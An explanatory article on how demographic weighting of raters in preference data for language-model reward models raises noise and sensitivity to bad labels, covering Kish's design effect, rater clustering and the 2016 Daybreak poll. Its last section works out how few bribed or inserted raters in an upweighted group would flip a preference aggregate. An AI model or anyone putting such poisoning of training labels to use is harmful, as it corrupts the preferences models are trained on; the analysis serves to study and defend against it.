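# How weighting up small demographic groups of raters amplifies noisy and poisoned preference labels

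## How raters are weighted to match a population

Large language models learn part of their behaviour from people who compare their answers. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and records which is better, and that choice is called a preference label. Developers collect many thousands of these labels, train a second model to predict them, and use its scores to adjust the language model's behaviour. The raters are whoever signed up on a crowdwork platform or answered a recruiter, so they are rarely a cross-section of any population, and some groups are almost absent.

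Survey researchers typically correct a lopsided sample by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups and less to answers from overrepresented ones, until the weighted sample has the same make-up as the population. Applying this correction to preference labels brings the aggregate closer to what the population would have chosen. It also counts each label from an underrepresented group several times, including labels that are mistaken or dishonest.

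### From choices to a reward model

The model that predicts the labels is called a reward model. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score r. Raters never supply such numbers, only choices, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

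Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. For each label, the training procedure computes a loss, −log σ(r(preferred response) − r(rejected response)), which is small when the reward model scores the preferred response well above the rejected one and large when it scores the rejected response higher. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the total loss. The reward model then scores new responses from the language model, and reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to produce responses that score well.

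Ordinarily every label counts the same in that total. Nothing in the mathematics requires this. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, write the general form, in which each label's loss has its own multiplier:

total loss = w₁ × loss₁ + w₂ × loss₂ + … + wₙ × lossₙ

A label with weight 10 affects the parameters as much as ten identical labels. Driss and colleagues raise or lower each label's weight according to whether the label helps the model on a small, trusted set of comparisons. This cut the loss on held-out comparisons in science, mathematics and coding by 15% relative to equal weights. Demographic weights enter the formula in the same way, but they depend only on how many people each group has in the pool and in the population, so a careless rater gets the same weight as a careful one from the same group.

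If many raters compare the same two responses, A and B, and the reward model can set the score gap for that pair freely, the weighted loss is smallest when σ(gap) equals the weighted share of raters who prefer A. A real reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it matches this share only roughly. The weighted share is still the training target, so a simple weighted percentage is a reasonable first approximation of the reward model.

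### Why the make-up of the pool matters

A skewed pool of raters does harm because demographic groups have different preferences. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses from a common set. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than white participants did. Preferences also vary with age. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, ranked 28 language models using comparisons by 23,404 people recruited through the company Prolific. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. One model from the company Mistral ranked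 first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55.

In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) audited nine publicly available reward models to find out whether these differences between people lead to differences in how well the models serve them. They used PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which some 1,500 participants from around the world scored model responses and answered a survey about themselves. From the scores they derived pairs of responses, one of which the participant preferred, and checked how often each reward model ranked the pair the same way. They averaged this agreement rate within groups defined by nine attributes: age, gender, employment, education, marital status, English proficiency, religion, ethnicity and location. They measured unfairness as the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement rates.

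Depending on the reward model, that gap ranged from 7.8 to 16.1 percentage points for religion, 3.5 to 8.4 for ethnicity, and 0.8 to 5.6 for gender. Li and colleagues say religion, ethnicity and location matter most.

The religion effect is real, but its size is probably overstated. The survey sorted people into about ten religious categories, and in a sample of 1,500 some of those must be very small, which makes their averages noisy. The highest of ten noisy averages will be well above the lowest even if the model treats everyone alike. One of the nine reward models had a religion gap of 10.1 points that was not significant in the audit's own test (p ≈ 0.22). The gaps for the other eight were clearly significant.

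Li and colleagues suspect that the score gaps between groups come from the supply of raters, since some regions have become centres of data labelling because English is common there and wages are low. They could not check this because developers seldom document who gave the feedback. Their remedy, FaRM, fine-tunes a finished reward model until responses written from different groups' perspectives get similar scores, without changing the pool of raters. On one model, this reduced the average gap from 5.9 to 3.4 points but lowered the score on a standard test of chat comparisons from 94.4 to 88.8. Reweighting addresses the suspected cause instead. A developer can try to correct the make-up of the pool by counting some raters' labels more than others, without hiring anyone new.

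### The post-stratification weight

To do this the developer first sorts raters into strata, groups that share the demographic traits used for weighting. Each rater then gets a post-stratification weight:

weight = stratum's share of the population ÷ stratum's share of the raters

A stratum whose share of raters equals its share of the population has a weight of 1. Weighting gives the same result as calculating the share of raters who prefer A in each stratum, then averaging those shares in proportion to each stratum's population.

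*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applied this survey practice to training text classifiers. The researchers started with 3,000 tweets, each with 12 human judgements of whether it was offensive and whether it was hate speech. From these they simulated a population with two equally common types of people. Type A was 5 to 30 percentage points less likely than the original annotators to call a tweet offensive, and type B was more likely by the same range. A representative pool supplied six A labels and six B labels per tweet. The researchers then removed three of the B labels for each tweet.

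That left six labels from A and three from B, so A made up 2/3 of the pool and B 1/3, while each was still 1/2 of the population. The weight for A is 1/2 ÷ 2/3 = 0.75, and the weight for B is 1/2 ÷ 1/3 = 1.5. Only the ratio between weights matters, so Eckman and colleagues multiplied both by 4/3 to get 1 and 2. A weight of 2 means that a label should appear twice, so they copied every B label once, which brought each tweet back to twelve labels.

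They trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on each version of the data and first measured calibration, which is how close the model's predicted probability came to the actual share of annotators who called a tweet offensive. Calibration got worse for models trained on the lopsided pools as the two types moved further apart. The model trained on the copied labels stayed close to the one trained on the representative pool. Accuracy on the yes-or-no question hardly differed among the models. Moving a prediction from 70% to 62% makes it better or worse calibrated without changing the yes-or-no answer.

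Copying worked less well for hate speech, with no clear gain in calibration or accuracy. When the two types differed moderately, the lopsided models were even better calibrated than the representative one. Eckman and colleagues' explanation is that there were too few positive labels to begin with, since annotators had applied the hate speech label in only 16.7% of cases. Signs of improvement did appear when they looked only at tweets on which the annotators had split fairly evenly, which supports this explanation.

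PAIR shows that demographic weighting works under favourable conditions. The simulated annotators differed only in type, the researchers knew everyone's type for certain, and the largest weight was just twice the smallest. Eckman and colleagues caution that real annotators sometimes misreport who they are, and that weighting removes bias only if the traits used in the weights are related to the labels. They also trained classifiers rather than reward models. Three copied labels add no information to the three originals, and if one of the originals was a mistaken click, the training data now contains that mistake twice.

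### Several traits at once

Most developers would want to match the population on more than one trait. The obvious way is to make a stratum, or cell, for every combination of traits, such as women aged 18 to 34 with a degree. The number of cells grows fast as traits are added. For *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the polling company YouGov weighted 2,000 respondents on gender crossed with four categories each of age, race and education. With two genders, that makes 2 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 128 cells, or fewer than 16 respondents per cell on average. A pool of 1,000 raters would average fewer than eight. Since people are not spread evenly over the cells, some cells will hold one rater and some none. A lone rater then represents everyone in the population with that combination of traits. If a cell is empty, the weighting formula divides by zero, and the developer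 has to merge the cell with a neighbour.

Raking is the usual way to avoid this problem. It matches the population on one trait at a time rather than on combinations of traits. Suppose that of 100 raters, 50 are young and urban, 20 young and rural, 20 old and urban, and 10 old and rural. The population is half young and half old, and 60% urban. The first step scales the 70 young raters down and the 30 old ones up until each age group has half the weight. Urban raters then have 69% of the weight, so the second step scales them down to 60% and rural raters up to 40%. This puts the age groups off by half a percentage point, so the next step adjusts for age again. After another round or so, the adjustments become negligible. The young urban raters each have a final weight of about 0.63, and the old rural ones 2.13.

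For YouGov's four traits, raking would need to match 14 totals, compared with 128 for full crossing. But raking doesn't use population figures for combinations of traits, so it gives the old rural raters about 21% of the weight whether their true share of the population is 15% or 30%. It can also still give a very high weight to someone who is rare on three or four traits, because the adjustments for different traits multiply.

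Recent work on language models often sets targets for one trait at a time. Petrova and colleagues adjust separately for age, ethnicity and politics, using US and UK census data. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) sets separate targets for seven traits and bases each rater's weight on their chance of selection in a lottery like those used to choose members of citizens' assemblies.

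### How common the practice is

Public preference datasets still rarely use explicit demographic weights. According to a comparison in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness data came from 115 annotators and was not balanced on age, gender or ethnicity. In a pool of that size, a demographic group that makes up 1% of the raters contains about one person.

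Researchers who care about balance mostly get it by choosing people. Zhang and colleagues built Meta's Community Alignment dataset from the choices of 3,603 annotators in five countries, and chose 2,215 of them for subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. PRISM has balanced subsets for the United States and the United Kingdom, but its full pool is less balanced. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLURAL* that over 65% of the participants are white and over 40% come from those two countries. For their own dataset, they sampled 100 survey respondents per country in proportion to sex, age and education. Ali and colleagues trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from the groups they wanted to compare.

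A few studies use actual weights. *KorNAT* (2024) tests how well language models reflect South Korean social values, using an online survey. People aged 60 and over made up 11.47% of respondents but 19.96% of the population. *KorNAT* weights the answers for age and gender, and then for education, region and income. Petrova and colleagues weight a leaderboard, which ranks finished models rather than training them. Sana and colleagues put weights into the training loss, in an academic experiment on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

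The companies' own projects for gathering public input have relied on recruitment as well. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans help write a set of principles for a chatbot, and sought a sample representative in age, gender, income and geography. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) drew on about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. OpenAI describes the participants as a wide spread of perspectives and mentions no demographic weighting. A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), turned the same participants' views into criteria for judging responses. One of its two scoring rules gives a criterion more weight the more people rated it, regardless of who they were. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the condensed version of the criteria often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives in the pool.

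Little is public about the labels behind commercial models. DeepMind reported in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), the paper on its Sparrow chatbot, that all of its raters lived in the United Kingdom and 81% were white. But Sana and colleagues note that detailed rater demographics are rare in public preference datasets. Without them, outsiders can't compute weights or check anyone else's. Companies may already be weighting their labels by demographic group, but there is no good way to tell.

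### A pool of 1,000 raters

A hypothetical example shows what weighting does when a group has very few raters. A developer has 1,000 raters, and each compares the same two responses, A and B, once. One stratum, D, makes up 10% of the population but only 10 of the raters.

| | Stratum D | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 10 | 990 |
| Share of raters | 1% | 99% |
| Share of population | 10% | 90% |
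| Weight per rater | 10 | 0.909 |
| Raters who prefer A | 6 (60%) | 506 (51.1%) |
| Share of all weight held by one rater | 1% | 0.091% |

Without weights, A's share is 51.2%, because 512 of the 1,000 raters prefer it. With weights, D's 60% counts for a tenth of the result and the other raters' 51.1% for nine tenths, so A's share becomes 6% + 46% = 52%. The developer could get the same figure by copying D's labels, as in PAIR. Each label from D would have to appear eleven times, because D's raters have 11 times the weight of the others.

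The rise from 51.2% to 52% matters because the reward model learns from the distance to 50%. If it fitted this one pair exactly, the score gap in A's favour would be 0.080 with weights and 0.048 without, an increase of two thirds. In real datasets, some raters label far more pairs than others, so Sana and colleagues divide each rater's weight by the number of comparisons that rater made.

A weight of 10 is high. The KorNAT figures for people over 60 imply a weight of about 1.7. But only about 3% of DeepMind's raters were 65 or older, in a country where nearly a fifth of the population is, so matching age alone would have required a weight of about six, before accounting for ethnicity or income. Vote counts can also remain uneven after deliberate recruitment. In the subset of Petrova and colleagues' data that appears in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), the largest ethnic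 group cast 14,266 votes and the smallest 1,392.

In the example, the ten members of D together hold 10% of the weight, matching their share of the population. Each holds 1%, compared with 0.1% without weighting. If one of the six who chose A had misread the question and meant B, correcting that label would move the weighted result from 52% to 51%. The same correction for a rater outside D would move it by less than 0.1 percentage points. Weights this uneven also reduce the pool's effective sample size below 1,000.

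## What unequal weights do to the noise in the result

If the developer recruited another 1,000 raters in the same way and asked the same question, A's share would be slightly different. Statisticians measure this noise by the variance, the average squared distance between such results and their long-run average. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and about 95% of results fall within two standard errors of the average. With equal weights, 1,000 raters who split almost evenly produce a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Unequal weights usually raise the standard error because the result depends more on a few people's answers.

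### Kish's formula

In 1965 the survey statistician Leslie Kish published a formula that estimates the increase from the weights alone. Von Davier (2026), in *A Corrected Welch–Satterthwaite Equation*, derives it in a few steps. Let y be a rater's answer (1 for A, 0 for B) and w the rater's weight. The weighted share of raters who prefer A is Σwy / Σw, where Σ sums over all raters.

Multiplying an answer by w multiplies its variance by w². If the raters answer independently of one another, the variances simply add up:

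variance of the weighted share = Σ(w² × variance of y) / (Σw)²

If every answer also has the same variance, σ², this becomes σ² × Σw² / (Σw)². A simple random sample of n raters with equal weights has a variance of σ² / n. Dividing the first by the second gives the design effect, the factor by which the weights raise the variance:

design effect = n × Σw² / (Σw)²

The effective sample size is n divided by the design effect:

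effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted raters who would give a result with the same amount of noise. If 400 of 1,000 raters have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0, the formula correctly gives 400.

In the running example, the weights add up to 1,000. The ten raters in stratum D, with a weight of 10 each, contribute 10 × 10² = 1,000 to Σw². The other 990 contribute 990 × 0.909² = 818. The design effect is therefore 1,000 × 1,818 / 1,000² = 1.82, and weighting reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 raters to 550, a loss of 450.

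*The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) gives a version of the formula for post-stratification weights. The design effect is the sum, over all strata, of the stratum's squared share of the population divided by its share of the raters. In the example, this is 0.1² / 0.01 + 0.9² / 0.99, which again comes to 1.82. Hadfield and Konya point out that having too few people from a group raises the design effect far more than having too many. D's share of the raters is 9 percentage points too low. If it were 9 points too high, at 19%, the design effect would be only 1.05.

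The effective sample size falls quickly when a group has fewer raters. It would be 355 with five raters from D instead of ten, and 92 with only one, who would need a weight of 100.

Real surveys can lose more of their effective sample size than the example does. Hadfield and Konya examined seven waves of Global Dialogues, an online survey of attitudes to AI with about 1,000 participants per wave from 50 to 70 countries. Matching the world population on country, gender and age produced an average design effect of 3.04. The average effective sample size was 189, partly because some participants fitted none of the strata in the population data. Matching on country and on urban or rural residence instead gave a design effect of 11.4 and an effective sample size of about 96, because few rural people take online surveys.

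### The exact variance in the example

Kish's formula assumes that answers vary equally in every stratum. For a choice between two responses, the variance of one answer is p(1 − p), where p is the share of the stratum who prefer A. This is largest when p is 50% and shrinks towards zero as the stratum becomes unanimous. The developer can avoid the assumption by calculating each stratum's contribution to the variance of the result separately, as the square of its population share times the variance of one answer, divided by its number of raters.

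| | Stratum D | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Population share, squared | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Variance of one answer | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Raters | 10 | 990 |
| Contribution to the variance | 0.000240 | 0.000204 |
| Share of the variance | 54% | 46% |

The total variance is 0.000444, so the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.6 without weights. The design effect is 1.78, which is close to Kish's 1.82 because both strata are fairly evenly split.

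So ten of the 1,000 raters cause more than half of the noise. D's figure of 60% has a standard error of about 15 points, and a tenth of that error carries over into the result. Hiring more raters from the majority hardly helps. Ten more raters from D would reduce the result's standard error from 2.1 points to 1.8, while even an unlimited number from the majority would leave it at 1.5.

The noise carries over to the reward model's target. The weighted labels imply a score gap of 0.080 in A's favour, but this gap has a standard error of 0.084, so the population could easily prefer B. The training loss does not account for that uncertainty, because it has the same form whether a stratum's labels come from ten people or ten thousand.

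The exact calculation can itself understate the noise when a group is small. Suppose all ten members of D had preferred A. The estimated variance of their answers would be zero, and the standard error of the whole result would be 1.4 points, lower than without weights. Ten people can easily agree by chance, even when the group they come from is divided. Kish's formula doesn't use the answers, so it at least avoids this mistake.

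### When the extra noise is worth it

Weighting is meant to remove bias, but it also adds noise, so the developer needs to compare the two effects. Suppose the shares observed in the example, 60% in D and 51.1% elsewhere, are also the true shares in the population. Without weights, A's share is then 0.8 points too low on average. Combining this bias with the standard error of 1.6 points gives a typical error of √(0.8² + 1.6²) = 1.8 points. Weighting removes the bias but gives a typical error of 2.1 points. For this one comparison, the developer would get closer to the population's view by not weighting.

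That changes if the groups disagree more or the pool is larger. With 1,000 raters, weighting lowers the typical error once D and the others differ by about 15 points. With a difference of 9 points, that takes about 3,000 raters, 30 of them from D. More raters reduce the noise but don't change the bias. The bias always favours the majority, which may be enough reason to weight even when doing so slightly increases the typical error.

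Little and Vartivarian (2005) show in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?* that weights add noise without removing bias if the traits behind them affect who takes part but not what people answer. This is a problem for preference data because a rater's demographic weight normally applies to every prompt. Age may influence which reply to a grieving user a rater prefers, but if it doesn't affect their judgment of which of two computer programs runs correctly, weighting by age only adds noise on that question.

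Surveys with many questions have the same problem. Little and Vartivarian suggest using weights only for the questions where they reduce the estimated error, which gave some gains in their simulations. This is difficult to do prompt by prompt because ten raters provide very little evidence about whether D differs from everyone else on any particular prompt.

Little and Vartivarian also show that weighting can lower the variance. Suppose a population has two equally large groups, one in which 90% prefer A and one in which 10% do. A random sample of 1,000 might contain 520 people from the first group and 480 from the second, which alone would raise A's share by 1.6 points. Post-stratification corrects this kind of imbalance and so reduces the standard error of A's share from 1.6 points to 0.95. Kish's formula does not reflect this reduction. For the 520–480 split, it gives a design effect just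 above 1, which implies a slight increase in variance.

The formula can be badly wrong in such cases. In *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, Zipf and Valliant (2025) estimated total spending by mental health organisations from a sample of 50, with larger organisations more likely to be selected. Kish's formula gave a design effect of 6.26, which would make the estimate only as precise as one from a simple random sample of eight. A formula that accounted for the link between size and spending gave 0.71, equivalent to a simple random sample of 70.

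Preference labels are unlikely to benefit this much, because few demographic groups differ by close to 80 points on which of two chatbot responses is better. In the running example, the difference between D and the others accounts for only 0.3% of the variance in the answers, so Kish's formula is a good approximation there.

### Raters who err together

Both calculations so far treat the raters' answers as independent. But raters who work for the same company may receive the same training, see the same upsetting material and hurry to meet the same quota. Their mistakes can then point in the same direction. Statisticians call such a group a cluster and describe how alike its members' answers are with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two members of a cluster are no more alike than any two raters, and 1 if members of a cluster always agree. For clusters of b raters each:

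clustering design effect = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes a way to audit preference data for the effects of raters' working conditions, and uses this formula to show how much clustering can reduce the effective sample size. If 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200 and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 20.9 and the effective sample size is about 48. At that ρ, a cluster of any size gives less information than ten independent raters would.

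The ρ of 0.1 is an illustration. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured this correlation among the raters who produce preference labels. If ρ were 0.01, the effective sample size would be 334 instead of 48, so the size of the problem is largely unknown.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a more reassuring result for a different kind of cluster, votes on the same prompt. It examines votes from Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two language models. Allowing for correlation within these clusters left the variance practically unchanged, but most of them contain a single vote because Arena users rarely submit identical prompts. The result has no bearing on raters who share an employer.

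A developer can calculate the weighting design effect before anyone answers, because it depends only on the weights. The clustering design effect depends on how similar the answers are, and estimating it requires records of who worked where. Kish multiplied the two to get a combined design effect. With clusters of 200 and a ρ of 0.01, the running example would have a design effect of 1.82 × 2.99 = 5.44 and an effective sample size of 184.

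*A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* (Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri, 1999) showed that the product is at least as high as the true design effect if all clusters are the same size. If cluster sizes differ, the product can be far too low. A developer who struggles to find members of D might recruit all ten through one agency. Suppose ρ is 0.1 within that agency and everyone else answers independently. The average cluster then contains barely more than one person, so Kish's product stays at 1.82. But the correlation nearly doubles D's contribution to the variance. The true design effect is about 2.6, the standard error is 2.6 points, and D accounts for 69% of the variance. If ten raters from the majority had shared the agency instead, the variance would have risen by less than half a percent.

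Multiple labels from one person also form a cluster. If each member of D compares 100 pairs, the developer has 1,000 labels from D, but they reflect only ten people's tastes. With a correlation of 0.1 between labels from the same person, those 1,000 labels give about as much information about what D generally likes as 92 independent ones. Collecting more comparisons from the same ten people therefore reduces the noise much less than adding the same number of independent labels would.

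Correlation makes a result less precise, but a shared error can also shift it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that raters under sustained strain start to favour emotionally validating responses. If a fifth of all labels came from such raters and their chance of choosing the validating response were 15 points higher, the overall share choosing it would rise by 3 points, whatever the correlation. Weights change the size of this shift. If only the ten raters in D were under strain, it would be 0.15 points without weights and 1.5 points with them.

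### One panelist in the 2016 election

In one well-documented case, a single heavily weighted person moved the results of an American opinion poll. During the 2016 presidential campaign, the University of Southern California (USC) and the *Los Angeles Times* ran the Daybreak poll, which followed a panel of about 3,000 people. According to USC, the poll invited a seventh of them each day to state the percent chance that they would vote and that they would choose Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton or someone else. Each published figure averaged the past week's answers. The poll weighted panelists so that the sample matched census figures on traits such as race and gender, and so that their reported 2012 votes matched that election's result.

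It was the only major poll that consistently showed Trump ahead. That October, the journalist Nate Cohn reported in the *New York Times* that this was partly because of a 19-year-old black man in Illinois who supported Trump. In some weeks, the man's weight was 30 times the average and 300 times the smallest. Cohn wrote, in a passage that FlowingData quotes, that the man could improve Trump's margin by one point. On his own, the man had lifted Trump's support among black voters above 10%. Clinton had recently taken the lead in a week when he did not take part.

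Arithmetic supports Cohn's estimate. In a panel of 3,000, a person with 30 times the average weight holds about 1% of the total weight. In the running example, each member of D holds the same share with a weight of only 10, because the pool is a third of the size.

The weight was large because the poll used very narrow groups. *The Dangers of Weighting Up a Sample* (Peng, 2016) quotes Cohn as saying that the poll had a separate target for men aged 18 to 21, who make up about 3.3% of adult citizens. Black men of that age were especially scarce in the panel. Cohn wrote that few national polls weight anyone up more than eight- or tenfold.

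The newspaper replied in *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn't distorting the polling averages* (2016). It said the man's effect was often less than a point and noted that the panel also included a young black man with a large weight who strongly supported Clinton. The pollsters had chosen narrow groups so that young minority voters would count in full, because some polls had gone wrong four years earlier by underrepresenting them.

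Arie Kapteyn, who directed the USC centre behind the poll, gave a fuller defence, which the statistician Andrew Gelman reproduced in his blog post *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting* (2016). Kapteyn explained that his team had chosen not to cap the largest weights because the sample might then have stopped representing young people and African Americans properly. The published confidence intervals took the weights into account. Whenever the man in Illinois took part, the interval for black voters widened to some 30 percentage points, and readers should not have drawn firm conclusions from changes within it. Leaving him out would have moved the national estimate by less than one percent. Kapteyn thought that including people with large weights made the estimate noisier but kept it unbiased.

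Gelman accepted that people should not read much into movements within a wide interval, but he thought the pollsters' estimator was poor and that they could have used a less noisy one. His preferred method, multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), draws on information from other groups when a group is very small, so a single person has less influence. He added that Cohn had also complained that the estimate was consistently too favourable to Trump, which a wide interval does not excuse. He also said Kapteyn was wrong to call the weighted estimate unbiased.

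Gelman did not explain that last point in the post, but the election soon illustrated it. The final Daybreak poll had Trump winning the popular vote by 3 points, but Clinton won it by 2. USC's researchers traced the error to an excess of rural voters. The newspaper explained in *Today, Trump said the L.A.Times poll 'did a great job. Shocking...'* (2017) that the pollsters had drawn equally from all ZIP codes, although rural ones have fewer residents. The weights ensured the right number of white women in their thirties, for example, but too many of those women lived in the countryside, where Trump was more popular. Weighting removes bias only if the people who take part resemble the rest of their stratum, and here they did not. When USC added urban and rural residence to the weights, Clinton led by one point.

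The man in Illinois was therefore a minor part of the poll's final error. Jill Darling, the survey's director, made this point in an interview for Data Skeptic's *Everything I've learned about the USC/L.A. Times poll*, though she acknowledged that leaving the weights untrimmed was "controversial". MRP would not necessarily have fixed the error either. Gelman himself wrote that it gives the wrong answer if a sample contains more Trump supporters than its demographics would predict. His criticism is strongest on the noise, because a wide confidence interval accurately describes a noisy estimate but does not improve it.

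Cohn could find the man because USC let registered users download each panelist's answers. A person with an extreme weight is by definition unusual, so access to individual answers may make them easy to identify. Darling's team worried that the man would recognise himself in the article, and USC changed its data access agreement. As far as anyone knows, he answered honestly, but a panelist who lied would have had just as much influence with the same weight.

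## How many corrupted raters change the aggregate

Suppose an attacker wants to exploit a large weight to make the developer in the running example conclude that the population prefers B. A's weighted share is 52%, so the attacker has to corrupt enough raters to push it below 50%.

The attacker does this through corrupted raters, meaning raters whose labels are dishonest, careless or machine-made. In a replacement attack, the attacker takes over existing raters, perhaps by bribing them or buying their accounts. In an insertion attack, the attacker adds new raters to the pool. If the corrupted raters belong to stratum D, replacement takes three of them and insertion takes six. Without weights, replacement would take 13 and insertion 25.

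### The influence of one rater

Post-stratification fixes each stratum's share of the result at its share of the population, and the raters in the stratum split that share equally. The most that one rater can move the result by changing their answer is therefore:

per-rater influence = stratum's share of the population ÷ number of raters in the stratum

This equals the rater's share of the total weight, so it is 1 percentage point for a member of D and 0.091 points for anyone else. Without weights, it would be 0.1 points for every rater.

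The influences of the 1,000 raters add up to 100 points with or without weights. Weighting only moves influence from one rater to another, so an attacker gains almost nothing from it without finding out who belongs to D. Making a randomly chosen rater vote for B lowers A's share by an average of 0.052 points with weights and 0.051 without.

*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) makes a limit on each voter's influence a formal requirement for voting systems. If no voter can move a score by more than L, then F dishonest voters can move it by at most F × L. In the running example, L is 1 point, a value determined by how many members of D happened to sign up rather than chosen by the developer. It would have been 10 points if only one member had signed up. The paper's aggregation rules fix L in advance.

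### Taking over existing raters

Dividing A's lead over 50% by the per-rater influence gives the number of replacements that would produce a tie. One more changes the outcome.

| | Stratum D | Everyone else | No weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of one rater | 1 point | 0.091 points | 0.1 points |
| A's lead over 50% | 2 points | 2 points | 1.2 points |
| Replacements needed | 3 | 23 | 13 |
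| Insertions needed | 6 | 46 | 25 |

Weighting makes the attack much easier in D and harder everywhere else. An attacker who can reach only majority raters needs 23 of them instead of 13. Most of that increase comes from A's larger lead, since weighting raised A's share from 51.2% to 52%. If A had 52% without weighting, the attacker would need 21.

These counts assume that the attacker knows how people would have answered, because taking over someone who already prefers B achieves nothing. Only six members of D prefer A, so an attacker who picked members of D at random would need to take over about five on average to get three of those six, and seven to be certain of it. Picking at random would also raise the average to about 45 raters outside D, and to about 25 without weights. This roughly doubles the number of raters the attacker must take over, but targeting D still requires by far the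 fewest.

The number of raters an attacker needs grows with the pool. If the developer had 100,000 raters, 1,000 of them from D, and the same percentages preferred A, the attacker would need 201 members of D or 2,201 other raters, compared with 1,201 raters if the labels were unweighted. Taking over 201 people is much harder than taking over three, although both are a tiny fraction of the pool. But a large pool gives little protection if it contains few members of D. With 100,000 raters but only ten from D, each of the ten would still have an influence of 1 point.

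The attacker may not have to approach people one by one either. If a developer hired all ten members of D through a single agency, a dishonest manager there could control 10% of the result, compared with 0.9% if the agency had supplied ten majority raters instead.

### Adding new raters

Insertion is weaker than replacement, with or without weights. Replacing a rater takes a vote from A and gives one to B, while inserting a rater only adds a vote for B. Without weights, A leads by 24 votes, 512 to 488. Each replacement cuts that lead by two votes and each insertion cuts it by one, so insertion takes about twice as many raters.

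With weights, D's share of the result stays at 10%, so each newcomer to D reduces the influence of its other members. The first newcomer to vote for B lowers D's support for A from 60% to 54.5%, which moves the overall result by 0.55 points. The sixth lowers it from 40% to 37.5%, which moves the result by 0.25 points.

If D already has n_D members, m newcomers make up m / (n_D + m) of the stratum. When all of them vote for B, A's overall share falls by:

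D's share of the population × D's original support for A × m / (n_D + m)

Six newcomers would lower A's share by 10% × 60% × 6/16 = 2.25 points, to 49.75%. Five would produce an exact tie. The newcomers must belong to D or be able to pass as members.

Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, derive the same fraction for classifiers. In their model, an attacker controls a share α of the training data and can place all of it in one group, which makes up a share r of the honest data. They prove that this can change the rate at which a given classifier assigns the positive label in that group by at most:

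α / ((1 − α) × r + α)

Six newcomers in a pool of 1,006 correspond to an α of about 0.6%. The formula then gives 37.5%, again 6/16, for D, where r is 1%, and 0.6% for the majority, where r is 99%. The newcomers can therefore shift D's support for A by at most 37.5 points. In the example they shift it by only 22.5 points, because four of D's ten original members already preferred B. They would reach the limit only if D had been unanimous for A.

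Dilution depends on the developer recalculating the weights after the newcomers arrive. If the developer instead calculated the weights once and gave a weight of 10 to everyone who later joined D, five newcomers would be enough, since A would have 520 of the 1,050 units of weight. Insertion could also shift the aggregate without limit, and a hundred such newcomers would hold half of all the weight.

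### The population-share ceiling

With up-to-date weights, attackers inside one stratum can never control more of the total weight than that stratum's share of the population. If all ten members of D voted for B, A's share would fall to 46%. Adding more attackers to D could push A's share toward 46% but never below it. A's lead is therefore safe from an attack through D if the other raters alone contribute more than 50 percentage points to A's share, which happens when more than 55.6% of them prefer A.

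This ceiling makes weighting a defence against very large insertion attacks. Without weights, 1,000 newcomers would make up half the pool and could bring A's share down to 25.6%. If they all joined D, weighting would keep A's share at 46.1%. Weighting switches from helping the attacker to hindering them once more than 100 newcomers join D. At 100, D makes up 10% of the pool and every weight is 1, so the weighted and unweighted results are the same.

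A single stratum with 10% of the population is a mild case. Suppose the pool contained five strata like D, each with ten raters and 10% of the population. Those 50 raters would hold half the weight, and the other 950 would share the rest. Each of the 50 would still have an influence of 1 point, so overturning a lead of 2 points would still take three replacements. But an attacker who controlled all 50, or 5% of the pool, could force a tie even if the other 950 all disagreed. Kish's formula gives this pool an effective sample size of 190.

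A survey could realistically have several small strata like D at once. The Global Dialogues surveys have an average design effect of 3.04, which is between the 2.65 that two such strata would produce and the 3.51 that three would.

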